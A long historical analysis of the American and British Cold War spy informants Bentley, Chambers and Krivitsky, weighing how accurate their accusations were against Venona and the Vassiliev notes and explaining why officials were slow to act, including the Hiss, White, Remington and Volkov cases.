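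Over the next few years, most of the people Bentley had accused refused to answer questions, invoking the Fifth Amendment, which protects witnesses from having to incriminate themselves. They included Perlo, Kramer, Glasser and Helen Tenney, formerly of the Office of Strategic Services. Their silence ruined some careers but gave prosecutors nothing to use. Others, including Currie and White, denied everything. White, who had a bad heart, testified in August 1948 and died of a heart attack a few days later, so no court tested the charges against him.

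Edward Fitzgerald, one of the two people who went to prison, was jailed for refusing to testify. He was a member of the Perlo group and had worked for the War Production Board. The government gave him immunity from prosecution, which took away his Fifth Amendment right to refuse, but he still would not testify. As historians note in their commentary in the Stalin Digital Archive, his conviction did not test whether Bentley was telling the truth.

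### William Remington

William Remington, the other person imprisoned, was an economist and, by Bentley's account, not a very important source. Answering questions made him easier to prosecute because it exposed him, like Hiss, to a charge of perjury. He admitted meeting Bentley and Golos but said he had given them nothing secret, and he denied that he had been a Communist.

At first Remington seemed to be winning. In September 1948 Bentley called him a Communist on the television programme *Meet the Press*, where she did not have a congressional witness's protection from libel suits, and he sued her and the broadcaster, NBC. His lawyers hired detectives, who found evidence that Bentley drank heavily and suffered from depression. She failed to appear before the board reviewing Remington's loyalty, and NBC settled the suit for $10,000.

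Remington's first perjury trial began in December 1950. Bentley testified, but the prosecution did not have to rely on her, because Remington's former wife Ann was willing to testify against him. The case depended largely on whether he had been a Communist, which Ann could speak about from her own knowledge. Prosecutors also found government files on a synthetic rubber process that Bentley remembered hearing about from him. She had once called this information vague and probably worthless, but in later testimony she called it "super-secret". Such embellishments were risky for a witness with no documents, since her critics could compare them with her earlier statements.

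The jury convicted Remington, but there had been serious irregularities in the indictment and the trial, and an appeal court set the verdict aside. The government tried him again. In 1953 a second jury found him guilty on two counts of perjury, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. Fellow inmates murdered him in the federal prison at Lewisburg, Pennsylvania, in November 1954.

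## How accurate were the accusations, and could anyone have known it then?

The juries that convicted Hiss and Remington decided only whether the two men had lied under oath. No court tested what Chambers and Bentley had said about most of the other people they named. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Bentley's testimony stayed largely unsubstantiated until the government released the Venona cables in 1995.

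Historians can now check the three informants' claims against those cables, the notes Vassiliev took in the KGB's archive, and the confessions of people the informants accused. The informants were generally accurate about who was secretly involved with Soviet intelligence or the Communist Party, but less reliable about what each person had done.

### How far to trust the Soviet records

The Venona cables are the best check on the accusations, because an NKVD officer writing to Moscow in 1944 could not have known what Bentley would tell the FBI a year later. But analysts read only part of the traffic, and many reports never went by cable, as Athan Theoharis, a historian of the FBI, points out in a chapter on the FAS website. So if someone Bentley named does not appear in the decrypted cables, that is only weak evidence that she was wrong about him.

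Being named in the messages isn't always incriminating either. When the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, released the texts, it held back some real names to prevent unfair speculation. Its example was a message in which an officer remarks only that Jones "may be approachable". That remark would be evidence only of the officer's hopes.

According to Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, matching a cover name to a person works best when the cables contain facts about the person's life and movements, as they did for Maclean and the atomic physicist Klaus Fuchs. The Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014) identifies ACORN as Bela Gold, an economist whom Bentley had named. The index gives no real name for many other cover names, some of which may belong to people she accused.

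Vassiliev's notes cover more ground, but other historians cannot see the files he copied. *Gorsky's List (II)*, on the pro-Hiss website, also points out that in 2002 Vassiliev said in pretrial hearings in London that his notebooks were still in Moscow and that he had smuggled out typed versions on floppy disks in 1996. The handwritten pages he had produced in London that February might therefore be copies of copies. This is a good reason not to rely on a single word or the layout of a page, but a weaker reason to doubt the notes as a whole, since they match Venona in many places and he began taking them before the cables were public.

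### Krivitsky's 61 agents

Writers often credit Krivitsky with exposing 61 Soviet agents in Britain. The number seems to come from Gordon Brook-Shepherd's *The Storm Petrels* (1977), cited in Spartacus Educational's *Why MI5 did not want you to know about Ernest Holloway Oldham* (2014). Brook-Shepherd counted almost a hundred agents worldwide, of whom 61 were either in the United Kingdom or working against its interests elsewhere. Only sixteen of them were British subjects. Publishers Weekly's *A Death in Washington* (2003), a review of Krivitsky's biography, places all 61 in the United Kingdom.

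This was a count of the people Krivitsky could name or describe, not of moles, still less of people MI5 could have arrested. The National Archives' catalogue entry for *KV 2/804*, one of his MI5 files, says only that his information led to "at least one British spy", John King.

Krivitsky reported three moles inside the Foreign Office, and he was probably right about all of them. King confessed. Ernest Oldham, who had headed the department that distributed coded telegrams, died in 1933, and Soviet archives later confirmed that he had been a source. The third was the idealist whom MI5 failed to identify. Most historians think he was Maclean, though Krivitsky may have mixed in details of John Cairncross, another Cambridge mole.

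Krivitsky's hint about the journalist in Spain was only partly accurate. He told MI5 that Maly had sent a young English aristocrat there to assassinate Franco, and that this man was a friend of the source in the Foreign Office. Philby did know Maclean, and Soviet files later showed that Moscow really had given Maly this wild-sounding order, with Philby in mind. But Philby was not an aristocrat, and that more ordinary detail would have misled an investigator.

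Krivitsky also told Jane Archer that Soviet intelligence would wait ten or fifteen years for a promising student to reach a useful post. He attributed the method to military intelligence, but it fits the NKVD's Cambridge recruits very well.

### How many of the names have support?

In their 1999 book on Venona, Haynes and Klehr counted 349 people in the United States who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence, and knew the real names of about half. Bentley identified 41 sources, so even the best-informed of the three knew about only part of the Soviet espionage there.

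Haynes and Klehr set out to count spies, not to assess the informants' accuracy. The table gives a rough minimum tally for one early list from each informant.

| List | People on it | With support from elsewhere | What the support shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krivitsky's Foreign Office sources | 3 | 3 | Spying in all three cases, if the third was Maclean |
| Officials Chambers named to Berle, 1939 | 18 | About 12 | Spying in some cases, only secret Party membership in others |
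| Hoover's first letter about Bentley's charges, 1945 | 14 | At least 10 | Soviet officers discussed them in cables as sources |

The figure of eighteen, which dcdave quotes from the historian Kathryn Olmsted, includes both former and current government employees. Two of the eighteen, Wadleigh and Vincent Reno, the man at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, later admitted passing information. Four more were Lee Pressman, Charles Kramer and the lawyers Nathan Witt and John Abt. Pressman told a congressional committee in 1950 that he had belonged to a secret Communist group with the other three. Alger Hiss, Noel Field, Laurence Duggan, Lauchlin Currie and the Treasury economists Frank Coe and Solomon Adler appear in Soviet records, though historians still argue about what some of those records mean.

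Bentley's ten are Silvermaster, White, Perlo, Currie, Kramer and the five people from the Office of Strategic Services. The records also support her account of her own job. In Vassiliev's notes from her file, Bentley, under one of her cover names, "Clever Girl", establishes contact with Silvermaster, who appears as "Pal".

Harold Glasser, whom Bentley named later that month, is one of her better-supported cases. In the Wilson Center's *White Notebook No.1*, Vassiliev copied a Soviet report on "Ruble", a financial adviser to the American representative in what was evidently French North Africa. Ruble had fully agreed to work for Soviet intelligence there, and Vassiliev wrote Glasser's name beside the passage. According to the same report, however, nobody had managed to contact him while he was abroad. A recruit could agree to spy and then supply nothing for months, which a count of confirmed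 agents would not show.

The six officials from 1939 and the four people from 1945 who remain outside the tally were not necessarily innocent, but the guilt of the others does not prove theirs. The tally has no column for false accusations because the surviving evidence rarely allows anyone to prove that a person was not a secret Communist. Still, some of the informants' statements about people were plainly wrong. For example, Berle's notes describe Alexander Trachtenberg, the Party's publisher, as the head of the Soviet secret police in the United States.

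### Errors and embellishments

Bentley's earliest statements are her best evidence. In 1945 she often told the FBI that she did not know something, or had heard it only from Silvermaster. She became more definite when she testified in public, for example about Remington's rubber process. She also claimed that her sources had told her in advance about the April 1942 Doolittle raid on Tokyo. But Ullmann, who later gave her Army Air Forces secrets, was still at the Treasury then, and it is hard to see who else in the group could have known.

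In 1953 Bentley told senators that Harry Dexter White, acting on Soviet instructions, had got the Treasury to give Moscow the printing plates for Allied occupation currency in Germany. This was a much larger charge than passing documents, and she does not seem to have made it in 1945. The Soviet government had asked for the plates openly, and other American officials also favoured handing them over. White may well have helped, but officials could have made the same decision without a conspiracy.

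Bentley wrote her memoir, *Out of Bondage*, after she had become a public figure, and *McCall's* magazine serialised it in 1951. By then she relied on public interest for most of her income. This casts little doubt on the names in her 1945 statement, which she gave before the public knew of her.

Chambers's memoir, *Witness*, follows the FBI's copy of *The Berle Notes* on the 1939 dinner, so the agreement between the two corroborates neither. His memory of organisations was better than his memory of dates. He told Murphy in 1945 that neither Field nor Duggan was connected with the underground, which had orders to leave them alone. He said their contact was Hede Massing. Both men could still have been Soviet sources, because Massing worked for the NKVD and Chambers for the GRU, and separate services would naturally tell their people to stay away from each other's recruits.

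### Alger Hiss

The strongest evidence against Hiss is still the package that Chambers hid in Brooklyn. A second argument, based on Soviet records, is that Hiss was the source with the cover name ALES. *"Ales" Is Still Hiss* (Haynes and Klehr, 2007) bases this argument on two messages from Gorsky. On 30 March 1945 he cabled that ALES had worked for the GRU continuously since 1935 and led a small group, mostly his relatives. After the Yalta conference, ALES had gone on to Moscow, where a senior Soviet official had passed on the GRU's thanks. Hiss was one of only a handful of American diplomats who made that trip with the Secretary of State.

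Chambers had told Berle about Hiss's brother and later accused Hiss's wife as well, which would explain the cable's mention of relatives. *The Mystery of Ales (Expanded Version)*, in The American Scholar, points out that until the mid-1990s historians generally accepted Chambers's claim that Hiss dealt with the Soviets from 1934 to 1938. But if Hiss was ALES, the cable extends those dealings by another seven years.

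Kai Bird and Svetlana Chervonnaya think Alger Hiss was not the Soviet source code-named ALES. Their best evidence is Gorsky's message of 5 March 1945, which survives in Vassiliev's notes. Gorsky reported that ALES had gone from Yalta to Mexico City and had not come back. Hiss had already returned to Washington, but Wilder Foote, another State Department official on the Moscow trip, was still in Mexico. Haynes and Klehr call Foote a red herring, and his career makes him a poor fit. He ran newspapers in Vermont for most of the 1930s and had no obvious way to lead a GRU group in Washington. Gorsky could easily have been a few days behind on ALES's travels, since ALES belonged to another service, but he is less likely to have been wrong about ten years of ALES's career.

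Kisseloff (2009), another defender of Hiss, sets out the other claims that Vassiliev's co-authors make from the notes before disputing them:

- Hiss talked to Massing about recruiting Field. If the notes are accurate, she did not invent her story for the second trial, as Craig suspects.
- Hiss was connected with Glasser. Bentley had heard something similar, since she told the FBI in 1945 that a man called Hiss in the State Department had taken Glasser away from Perlo's group and put him in touch with a Russian. She thought his first name was Eugene.
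- Hiss's real name appears in Soviet files and correspondence.

These are more convincing together than separately, because Bentley and Massing belonged to different networks. The weakest of the Soviet documents is Gorsky's December 1948 list of people whom defectors had exposed, which places Hiss in Chambers's group. *Gorsky's List (I)* makes several complaints about errors in the list and notes that by then Soviet officials had plenty of material about Chambers from their American offices and the press. Gorsky might have taken Hiss's name from the newspapers, because Chambers had publicly accused Hiss four months earlier.

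The identification of ALES has a similar flaw. When an FBI official proposed Hiss in May 1950, he relied partly on what Chambers had said about the family, and to that extent the identification doesn't independently corroborate Chambers. The evidence that ALES travelled from Yalta to Moscow doesn't depend on Chambers, and it probably matters most.

Confessions don't settle the case against Hiss. Pressman, who admitted his own membership, said that Hiss had not belonged to the group while Pressman was in it. Another former member, Nathaniel Weyl, testified in 1952 that Hiss had belonged. Field told Hungarian interrogators in 1954 that Hiss had been a Soviet source, but he was then a prisoner of a police force that tortured people, and he denied it after his release.

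Most historians of Soviet espionage now think Hiss was a source in the 1930s, and most of those also think he was ALES, though the case for the 1930s can hold even if he was not. Allen Weinstein began his research with some sympathy for Hiss but concluded in *Perjury* (1978) that he was guilty, well before Venona or Vassiliev's notes became available.

### Harry Dexter White

Bentley never met White, so her evidence against him was hearsay. Chambers had known him and produced several pages of notes in White's handwriting from early 1938. The notes are fairly strong evidence that White gave Chambers official information, though they don't prove that White knew where the pages would end up.

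Venona comes closer to proving that. In a cable of August 1944, a Soviet officer described a visitor's conversation with JURIST, whom the FBI later identified as White. JURIST discussed American policy and how to arrange further meetings. He said that he was not worried about his own safety, but that exposure would cause a political scandal. He suggested talking for up to half an hour while driving in his car. That November, Soviet officers discussed helping with his daughter's school fees.

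James Boughton, a historian of the International Monetary Fund, has made the best case for White. He argues that White's job was to deal with foreign governments, including the Soviet Union, an ally that Washington badly wanted in the new monetary system. White may have spoken freely to Soviet officials because he thought it would help, and the officers who wrote the cables had good reason to present a talkative contact as a recruit. Boughton is right that much of what White discussed was ordinary diplomacy, and there is little sign that White wrecked any American policy on Moscow's behalf. But White also proposed holding conversations in a moving car, which officials do not normally do in ordinary diplomacy. Most historians who have studied the cables think he knowingly passed information, and argue mainly about his motives and how much harm he did.

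The disagreement over Currie is similar but less one-sided. According to Austin Academics, a teaching site, Haynes and Klehr find the evidence against him "convincing and substantial", while his biographer Roger Sandilands cites former Soviet intelligence officials who do not consider him a spy. Chambers told Berle in 1939 only that Currie was a sympathiser who had helped various Communists but never went the whole way, and that may still be about right.

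### What officials could have known

Hardly any of this evidence was available when officials had to decide whom to believe. Meredith Gardner's paper on cover names in the Soviet cables, since published by the CIA, is dated 30 August 1947. The FBI connected the cover names ALES with Hiss and JURIST with White only in 1950, after Hiss's conviction and White's death.

MI5 could judge Krivitsky by his record, which was good by February 1940. He had been right about King, the Nazi-Soviet pact and Deutsch. Verne Newton, whom Spartacus Educational cites, argues that MI5 could also have identified the second source, because only six to eight university graduates passed the Foreign Office's entrance examination each year. Krivitsky had said the source had been active since 1936, so an investigator might have started with the 42 to 56 men who entered from 1930 to 1936.

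This is a manageable number of files, and Newton's point deserves more attention than it gets. But it holds only if the source had entered recently by examination, and King, for one, had not. It also does not correct the false clue about Eton and Oxford. MI5 could have known in 1940 that Krivitsky was reliable about Soviet operations without knowing which of his biographical details to believe.

### Comparing the two lists

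The FBI could also test Chambers and Bentley by comparing the names each gave. Of the eighteen current and former officials Chambers named to Berle, at least four were also among the 37 federal employees Bentley named in 1945: Kramer, Coe, Adler and Currie. Alger Hiss would be a fifth if Bentley's "Eugene" Hiss was him. The names in Berle's notes are probably accurate enough for this comparison, since Berle told Lane in 1950 that the typed copies reflected his original notes fairly accurately.

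To see how surprising four shared names would be, suppose that Washington had 10,000 officials who might plausibly have ended up on such a list, and that each informant had picked names from them at random. The 10,000 is an assumption, not a historical estimate. Each person on Chambers's list would then have a chance of 37 in 10,000 of being on Bentley's. The expected overlap is

18 × 37 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.07 names.

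An overlap of four names is about sixty times the number expected by chance, and the probability of getting at least four by chance is roughly one in two million. Even in a pool of only 1,000 officials, the expected overlap would be 0.67 and the probability of four or more about one in 300, so Chambers and Bentley were not naming officials at random.

Some overlap between the names Chambers and Bentley gave was to be expected, because both had moved in the same Communist circles, where a fairly small number of lawyers and economists knew each other from work, the Party or both. An August summary (FBI, 1946) recorded Glasser in contact with Adler and with Allan Rosenberg, another man Bentley had named. People like these would turn up on any list that came from inside the group.

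If both informants instead drew their names from a circle of 167 people, the expected overlap would be 18 × 37 ÷ 167, or almost exactly four. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the number of marked fish they catch a second time. The lists were six years apart and neither was a random sample, so 167 is not a reliable estimate of the number of secret Communists in Washington. Still, four shared names are what one would expect if the two informants knew the same circle, whether it was full of spies or mostly made up of people who went to meetings and read Marx.

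Shared gossip could have the same effect. If people in the Party wrongly believed that a sympathetic official was one of them, both couriers might have heard it and repeated it in good faith. Even two liars could have produced some overlap by naming people with left-wing reputations. This is more than a theoretical possibility, because most of the people Chambers named, in Olmsted's view, either held minor posts or were already widely suspected of Communism. The overlap makes it quite likely that both informants had really been inside that world, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular person on both lists had given away secrets.

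The fourteen officials who appear only on Chambers's list don't count heavily against him either. Several had left the government by the time Bentley took over from Golos, and others had belonged to GRU networks she had no reason to know about.

The FBI had held Berle's notes since June 1943, so it first had both full lists when Bentley signed her statement on 30 November 1945. A careful clerk could have compared them in an afternoon. Coe, who became secretary of the International Monetary Fund six months later, was on both. White was only on Bentley's, because Chambers had left him out in 1939, apparently believing he had persuaded White to stop.

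## What explains the delays?

Officials lost most of the time at a different stage in each of the four cases. The table measures each delay from the day an informant or an intermediary first warned a British or American official.

| | John King | Donald Maclean | Chambers's names | Bentley's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disclosure | 3 September 1939 | 3 September 1939 | 2 September 1939 | 7 November 1945 |
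| Time to reach the responsible agency | 1 day (Foreign Office) | 4 months (MI5) | 32 months (FBI) | None (FBI) |
| Time to first investigative step | 1 day | About 18 months | 32 months | 2 weeks at most |
| Time to loss of access | 1 day | 11 years 8 months | 7 years 3 months (Hiss) | From 4 months (the first to lose their jobs) to 7 years (Frank Coe) |
| Time to legal outcome | 45 days: ten years in prison | No prosecution | 10 years 4 months: Hiss convicted of perjury | Over 7 years: Remington finally convicted of perjury |

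Some of these figures depend heavily on the starting date. Valentine Vivian of SIS was already writing to MI5 about King's handler and his Foreign Office contacts in March 1938, and counted from then, King's case took a year and a half instead of a day. The Foreign Office also heard about Maclean in September 1939, but the message confused him with somebody else, so the table counts from when MI5 could question Krivitsky in person. The FBI already had files on 21 of the people Chambers mentioned, so it knew about some of them before the 32 months were up.

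The long delays came at different stages in the three cases. Nobody gave the FBI Chambers's names for nearly three years. MI5 had Krivitsky's information about Maclean within months but then hardly looked for him. The FBI investigated Bentley's contacts at once but could not prove much against them. An explanation that fits one case therefore tends not to fit the others.

### Vague leads

The King and Maclean cases are the best evidence that vague leads contributed to the delays, since only King's lead included a surname that someone could look up in a staff list.

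The cases of Chambers and Bentley count against this explanation, because they gave dozens of surnames and most of those people still kept their jobs for months or years. The early part of King's case also counts against it, because finding him from what the British services knew about his handler in 1938 would have taken only a modest amount of work. When a lead was vague, somebody had to decide that the work was worth doing.

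Officials also tend to be slow to pass on vague leads. In September 1945 Gouzenko, the defector in Ottawa, reported that an assistant to an American Assistant Secretary of State was a Soviet spy. Hoover told the White House on 12 September, in a letter the CIA has published, but added that he was not telling the State Department "in the absence of further identifying data". He sent the department a long account within a fortnight. The delay kept the clue from the people best able to identify the man, but a short delay is easy to defend, since a rumour about an unnamed assistant casts suspicion on everyone who fits the description, and the wrong person might hear it.

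### Leads that nobody had the job of pursuing

Berle is the clearest example of an official who kept information to himself. He could easily have shared it. On 12 February 1941, two days after Krivitsky died, Berle had a long meeting with Hoover and the head of Army intelligence to try to settle their quarrel over who could collect intelligence in New York, according to Webb. On 28 February, Berle asked the FBI to contact him about Chambers, but he didn't pass on what Chambers had said.

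The FBI could also be quick when Berle wanted something. In January 1942 he told one of its agents that its Latin American service was neglecting the lower classes in South America. Hoover wrote "Take steps at once" in the margin of the report, and within a month he had sent Berle a letter describing what the FBI was doing about it. By then the FBI had been working on its background inquiry into Chambers for about five months. On 28 February 1942, a year to the day after he first raised Chambers's name, Berle wrote in his diary that cooperation with the FBI in Latin America was "working out beautifully". Berle and Hoover both saw Latin America as their job. But Chambers had told Berle his story as a guest, over drinks, before Berle had any responsibility for intelligence, and Berle seems never to have come to treat it as part of his intelligence work.

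An official without responsibility for spies could still pass a warning on, as Victor Mallet did from the British embassy in King's case. Mallet had some advantages over Berle, because his informant wanted the British to act and the suspect worked for Mallet's own department. Bentley didn't have to rely on such an official because she went directly to the FBI.

No one was clearly responsible for pursuing Krivitsky's second lead, though nobody hid it. *The Foreign Office 'Thought Police'* (Lomas and Murphy, 2023) describes how the Foreign Office had almost no security staff before 1940. One man, a Mr Cheeseman, looked after the locks, keys, safes and cipher books of every British embassy and consulate. The office appointed its first Chief Security Officer, William Codrington, in February 1940, while Krivitsky was in London or had only just left. Codrington, a company director and former diplomat,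 had no salary or permanent security staff. He later fell out with MI5 after its officers asked him to stop interrupting while they questioned Churchill's cook about a leak, and he became "extremely cagey", according to Guy Liddell of MI5. The Foreign Office had no proper security department until 1946. An MI5 officer who wanted to know which young diplomats could have borrowed a particular SIS paper in 1937 would have struggled to find anyone there whose job was to help.

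### Germany first, then the alliance

In late 1940 the FBI had so much other work that a second-hand story about someone's past work for the Soviets could easily wait. On 18 October its New York office sent headquarters the first report of an unnamed former Soviet agent, who later turned out to be Chambers. Six days later, Hoover finished a survey for President Roosevelt of the bureau's counter-espionage work. FBI agents were running a short-wave radio station that German intelligence believed was its own. The FBI had informants in more than 1,200 factories and was inspecting another 243 for weaknesses. It expected about 900,000 offences against the new conscription law and wanted 1,085 agents for those cases alone. On one day it had received 2,985 complaints about espionage, sabotage and other threats to internal security.

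Hoover's survey also shows that the FBI had not forgotten the Russians, since he claimed to have Soviet agents under observation along with German, French and Italian ones. He thought it better to leave such people at liberty except in extraordinary cases, because watching them kept revealing new names, so some of the delay was deliberate. The British caught King in the first month of the war despite their preoccupation with Germany. That preoccupation may even have hurt him, because after the Nazi-Soviet pact British officials had reason to fear that papers sent to Moscow would go on to Berlin.

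The alliance with the Soviet Union came too late to explain why the two 1939 warnings first stalled. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Berle had held Chambers's names for twenty-one months, and sixteen months had passed since Krivitsky recognised the SIS paper. Stalin was Hitler's partner throughout that period, which ought to have made both leads more urgent. Bentley came forward after the war had ended.

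The alliance may have helped to keep those leads dormant, but it did not stop the FBI from investigating Soviet officers. On 10 April 1943, agents listening in on the California home of Steve Nelson, a Communist Party official, heard a visitor count out money for him. The FBI identified the visitor as Vassili Zubilin, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, and Hoover told the White House on 7 May. The State Department was more eager to please Moscow. In December 1944 the Secretary of State, Edward Stettinius, assured Roosevelt that he had arranged to offer the Soviets some of their own code material that an American agency had come across. By then, Army codebreakers had been working on Soviet cables for almost two years.

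In August 1943 the FBI received an anonymous Russian letter from somebody who knew Soviet intelligence well and apparently doubted that the Americans would act against an ally. The letter identified Zubilin as the head of Soviet intelligence in the United States and gave his real name, Zarubin. It listed his assistants, with their cover jobs and in some cases their weaknesses. The writer claimed that two of them were cowards who would give away all their agents if arrested. The writer also claimed that Zubilin was secretly working for Japan and his wife for Germany, and suggested telling a colleague named Mironov, who would shoot Zubilin on the spot.

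A CIA officer, probably William Harvey, reviewed the letter in February 1948. Nearly everything the FBI had been able to check had proved correct, except the connection with Germany and Japan. The FBI could not find a channel through which the Zubilins might have passed anything to either country. The officer thought the writer had probably added this charge because the Americans might do nothing about Soviet diplomats "unless some betrayal to the common enemy was alleged".

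Nobody ever identified the writer, so that is only a guess, though an attractive one. He may have believed the charge or hated Zubilin, and the 1948 memorandum itself raises the possibility of a grudge dating from the purge of Red Army intelligence. Even if the guess is right, it only tells us what a Soviet insider expected of the Americans. Their actual response was more mixed. By February 1944 Hoover was repeating several of the letter's claims in instructions to an agent in Mexico. He added that his men had seen Zubilin meeting at three and four in the morning with one of the assistants named in the letter. But Washington did not expel the officers, who began going home in the summer of 1944 because of a Soviet inspection. Those with diplomatic immunity could not have been tried.

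### Distrust of the informants

British officials distrusted Krivitsky both before and after they caught King. Their distrust did little harm in King's case because they could check Krivitsky's claim without relying on his word.

Suspicion of former Communists did more harm in Chambers's case, because the FBI spent six and a half months checking his background before anyone could speak to him. Only a former Communist could have known what Chambers knew, so the FBI was treating the source of his knowledge as a reason to wait. Some checking was sensible, but agents could have checked him and talked to him in the same week.

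The label "ex-Communist" doesn't fully explain the delays. SIS officers were also dismissive of Jack Hooper, who had worked for SIS, apparently because he was out of favour.

The FBI believed Bentley almost immediately, although she was a former Communist and a woman. In 1948 reporters mocked her in ways they would hardly have mocked a man. This damaged her as a public witness and may have hurt the government in court, but it did not slow the investigation, which was already nearly three years old.

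### Trust in one's own kind

Robert Cecil, a diplomat who later worked with Maclean, wrote that the pre-war service had "the compactness of family", with areas one did not pry into. It relied on a tradition of public service in the class it recruited from. Its reaction to King's arrest fits this description. The Foreign Office blamed the leaks on temporary clerks, former First World War officers who had got into debt, so in 1940 it ruled that only established staff could work on communications.

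Snobbery only partly explains why officials suspected clerks and servants rather than diplomats. Lomas and Murphy also describe a servant at the Rome embassy who worked for both Italian and Soviet intelligence, and the ambassador's valet in Ankara who passed information to the Germans during the war. Together with Oldham and King, these cases formed a fairly consistent record of leaks through clerks and servants. But the record included only people who had been caught, and nobody had been looking for spies among the diplomats.

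Some evidence counts against the idea that the Foreign Office could not imagine a traitor of its own class. In January 1940, the month Krivitsky arrived in London, SIS reported that secret papers from one of the office's political departments had reached Germany. Alexander Cadogan, the office's permanent head, wrote in his diary, "I can trust no-one". He then appointed Codrington, so he was at least willing to consider that someone in the office was disloyal, though he may have suspected the typists rather than officials of his own class.

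Comparing King with Maclean cannot settle how much class mattered. King was a temporary clerk and Maclean a minister's son, but investigators also had King's name and his bank payments. If Krivitsky had known Maclean's surname and only a muddled biography of King, King might have escaped detection until 1951. In Washington, good manners and a good career probably gave suspects some of the protection that class gave them in London. Most of the House committee wanted to drop its inquiry after hearing Hiss, a far more polished witness than Chambers. But that hearing came nine years after Chambers's dinner with Berle, and the FBI was willing to follow an Assistant Secretary of the Treasury.

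### Believing a charge and proving it

Of all the explanations, this one has the strongest support from a single case, Bentley's. The FBI believed her, assigned about 250 agents and still could not put together an espionage prosecution. King's case is the exception, because he confessed.

The difficulty of proof mostly affects the bottom row of the table. It is a weaker excuse for leaving people in sensitive posts, although officials thought they could not remove White without explaining why. It also does not explain the first years of delay in Chambers's case, when nobody had got far enough to need proof. By the time anyone did, the time limit for prosecuting Hiss over the 1938 documents had passed. Earlier delay had largely caused the problem of proof in that case. The same was true to a lesser degree of Bentley's accusations, since most of the acts she described were years old when she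 reported them.

### Party politics

On 16 August 1948, less than two weeks after Chambers first accused Hiss in public, members of President Truman's staff met Attorney General Tom Clark and one of his deputies. George Elsey, a White House aide, recorded their agreement that the Justice Department should "make every effort" to find out whether Chambers was guilty of perjury. Clark would supply a list of the information Bentley claimed to have obtained, and the White House would work out how much of it Moscow could have had through official channels during the war. Elsey wrote that they wanted to show Bentley had not given the Russians any secrets they didn't already have. They also discussed referring the whole subject to a bipartisan commission.

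The memorandum was written in an election year and reads like preparation for a defence. Testing the accusers was legitimate, and Chambers had lied. But Elsey wrote down the conclusion about Bentley before anyone had gathered the facts. Only one item on his list bears on whether the people she named should still be in the government, and it concerns how Remington had kept one post and then moved to two others.

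On 16 December, the day after a grand jury indicted Hiss, Truman wrote to Clark. He wanted a statement from the FBI about how the House committee's "meddling" had dried up sources of information. He wrote that the committee had "contributed to the escape of certain communists who should have been indicted". So in private Truman accepted that there had been guilty people to indict. His complaint may have been partly fair, because publicity warns suspects and makes witnesses less cooperative. But in Bentley's case, Moscow had already warned her contacts in 1945, and the grand jury had heard her several times before the committee did.

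Both memoranda show that politics distorted the argument in 1948, but they were written years after the disclosures and can't explain what Berle did in 1939 or what the FBI did in 1941. Roosevelt may have dismissed the subject for political reasons, but that is only a guess. In Britain, governments of both parties left Maclean in place. Politics also shortened one of the delays. Without a Republican committee looking for material to use against a Democratic administration, Hiss would probably never have sued Chambers, and Chambers might have left his package in Brooklyn.

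### Moles inside the services

A different explanation is that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the services the informants spoke to, so moles could suppress the warnings. This happened, most clearly in Istanbul in 1945.

Konstantin Volkov was officially the Soviet vice-consul there, but he was actually the deputy head of Soviet intelligence in Turkey. On 27 August he wrote to his British counterpart, Chantry Page, asking for a meeting. Hale's *Espionage, Double-Dealing and Mystery* says that Page lost the letter and forgot about it. Volkov came in person with his wife on 4 September and returned nine days later with his terms. He wanted asylum, new identities and £50,000. In exchange he offered the names of 314 Soviet agents in Turkey and 250 in Britain.

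Nine of the agents in Britain were officials. News reports on the British files differ on where they worked. Channel 4's *How MI6 failed to spot the mole in its ranks* puts two in the Foreign Office and seven in intelligence, while The Independent's *Last secrets of notorious spy Kim Philby revealed* puts seven in the Foreign Office and two in intelligence. Channel 4 is probably right, because Hale also counts two diplomats, whom he takes to be Maclean and Burgess. Volkov described one of the others as "fulfilling the functions of the head of a section" of British counter-espionage in London. Philby then headed Section IX of SIS, which worked against the Soviet Union.

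Volkov warned that Soviet intelligence could read British cables, so the consulate sent his offer to London by diplomatic bag, which took about a week. Stewart Menzies, the head of SIS, handed it to Philby. Philby alerted his Soviet handler, persuaded Menzies to send him to Istanbul to deal with Volkov, and arrived between 26 and 28 September. He and Page telephoned the Soviet consulate in the first days of October but could not reach Volkov. Soviet officers had drugged Volkov and his wife and carried them on stretchers to an aircraft for Moscow, where they were tortured and killed. Accounts differ on whether the couple were taken away days before Philby landed or a few hours before his last call.

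How much of the month's delay was Philby's doing depends on a date that Hale seems to have wrong. He has the consulate's report reaching London on 9 September, four days before Volkov delivered his terms by Hale's own chronology. Unless the consulate sent an earlier report, the papers must have arrived around the 20th. On that reckoning, about thirty days passed between Volkov's letter and Philby's arrival:

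- Page's forgetfulness took 8 of them.
- Volkov took 9 days to come back with his terms.
- The diplomatic bag took about 7.
- Philby took 6 to 8.

Rivalry between departments added to the delay. Cyril Machray, the SIS station chief in Istanbul, could probably have hidden the Volkovs within days, but the diplomats told him nothing until Philby came. The British ambassador reportedly did not want spies in his embassy. Ordinary muddle therefore accounts for more of the lost time than treachery does. Treachery made the delay fatal, because a slow but honest service might still have found Volkov waiting.

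Afterwards, Philby reported that Volkov had probably given himself away. Luckily for Philby, a member of the consulate admitted to mentioning Volkov's name on a telephone line that the Soviets could tap. Menzies accepted this explanation and, according to Channel 4, ruled out an investigation. Philby answered "Indeed" when Nicholas Elliott, an old friend from SIS, confronted him in Beirut in 1963 and asked whether he had passed on the Volkov business.

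Hale finds it inexplicable that anybody gave Philby the case when he was "fairly clearly" one of the agents Volkov had described. That is easier to see now, because both British services had several heads of section who worked on counter-espionage, and the description would have fitted more than one of them. But this was a reason to keep the papers away from all of them until somebody had talked to Volkov. The National Archives' catalogue entry *Konstantin Volkov, Vice-Consul, Soviet Embassy, Istanbul* lists the Foreign Office's file on Volkov for 1951 to 1955 as closed, so what officials thought about the affair after Maclean fled is still partly unknown.

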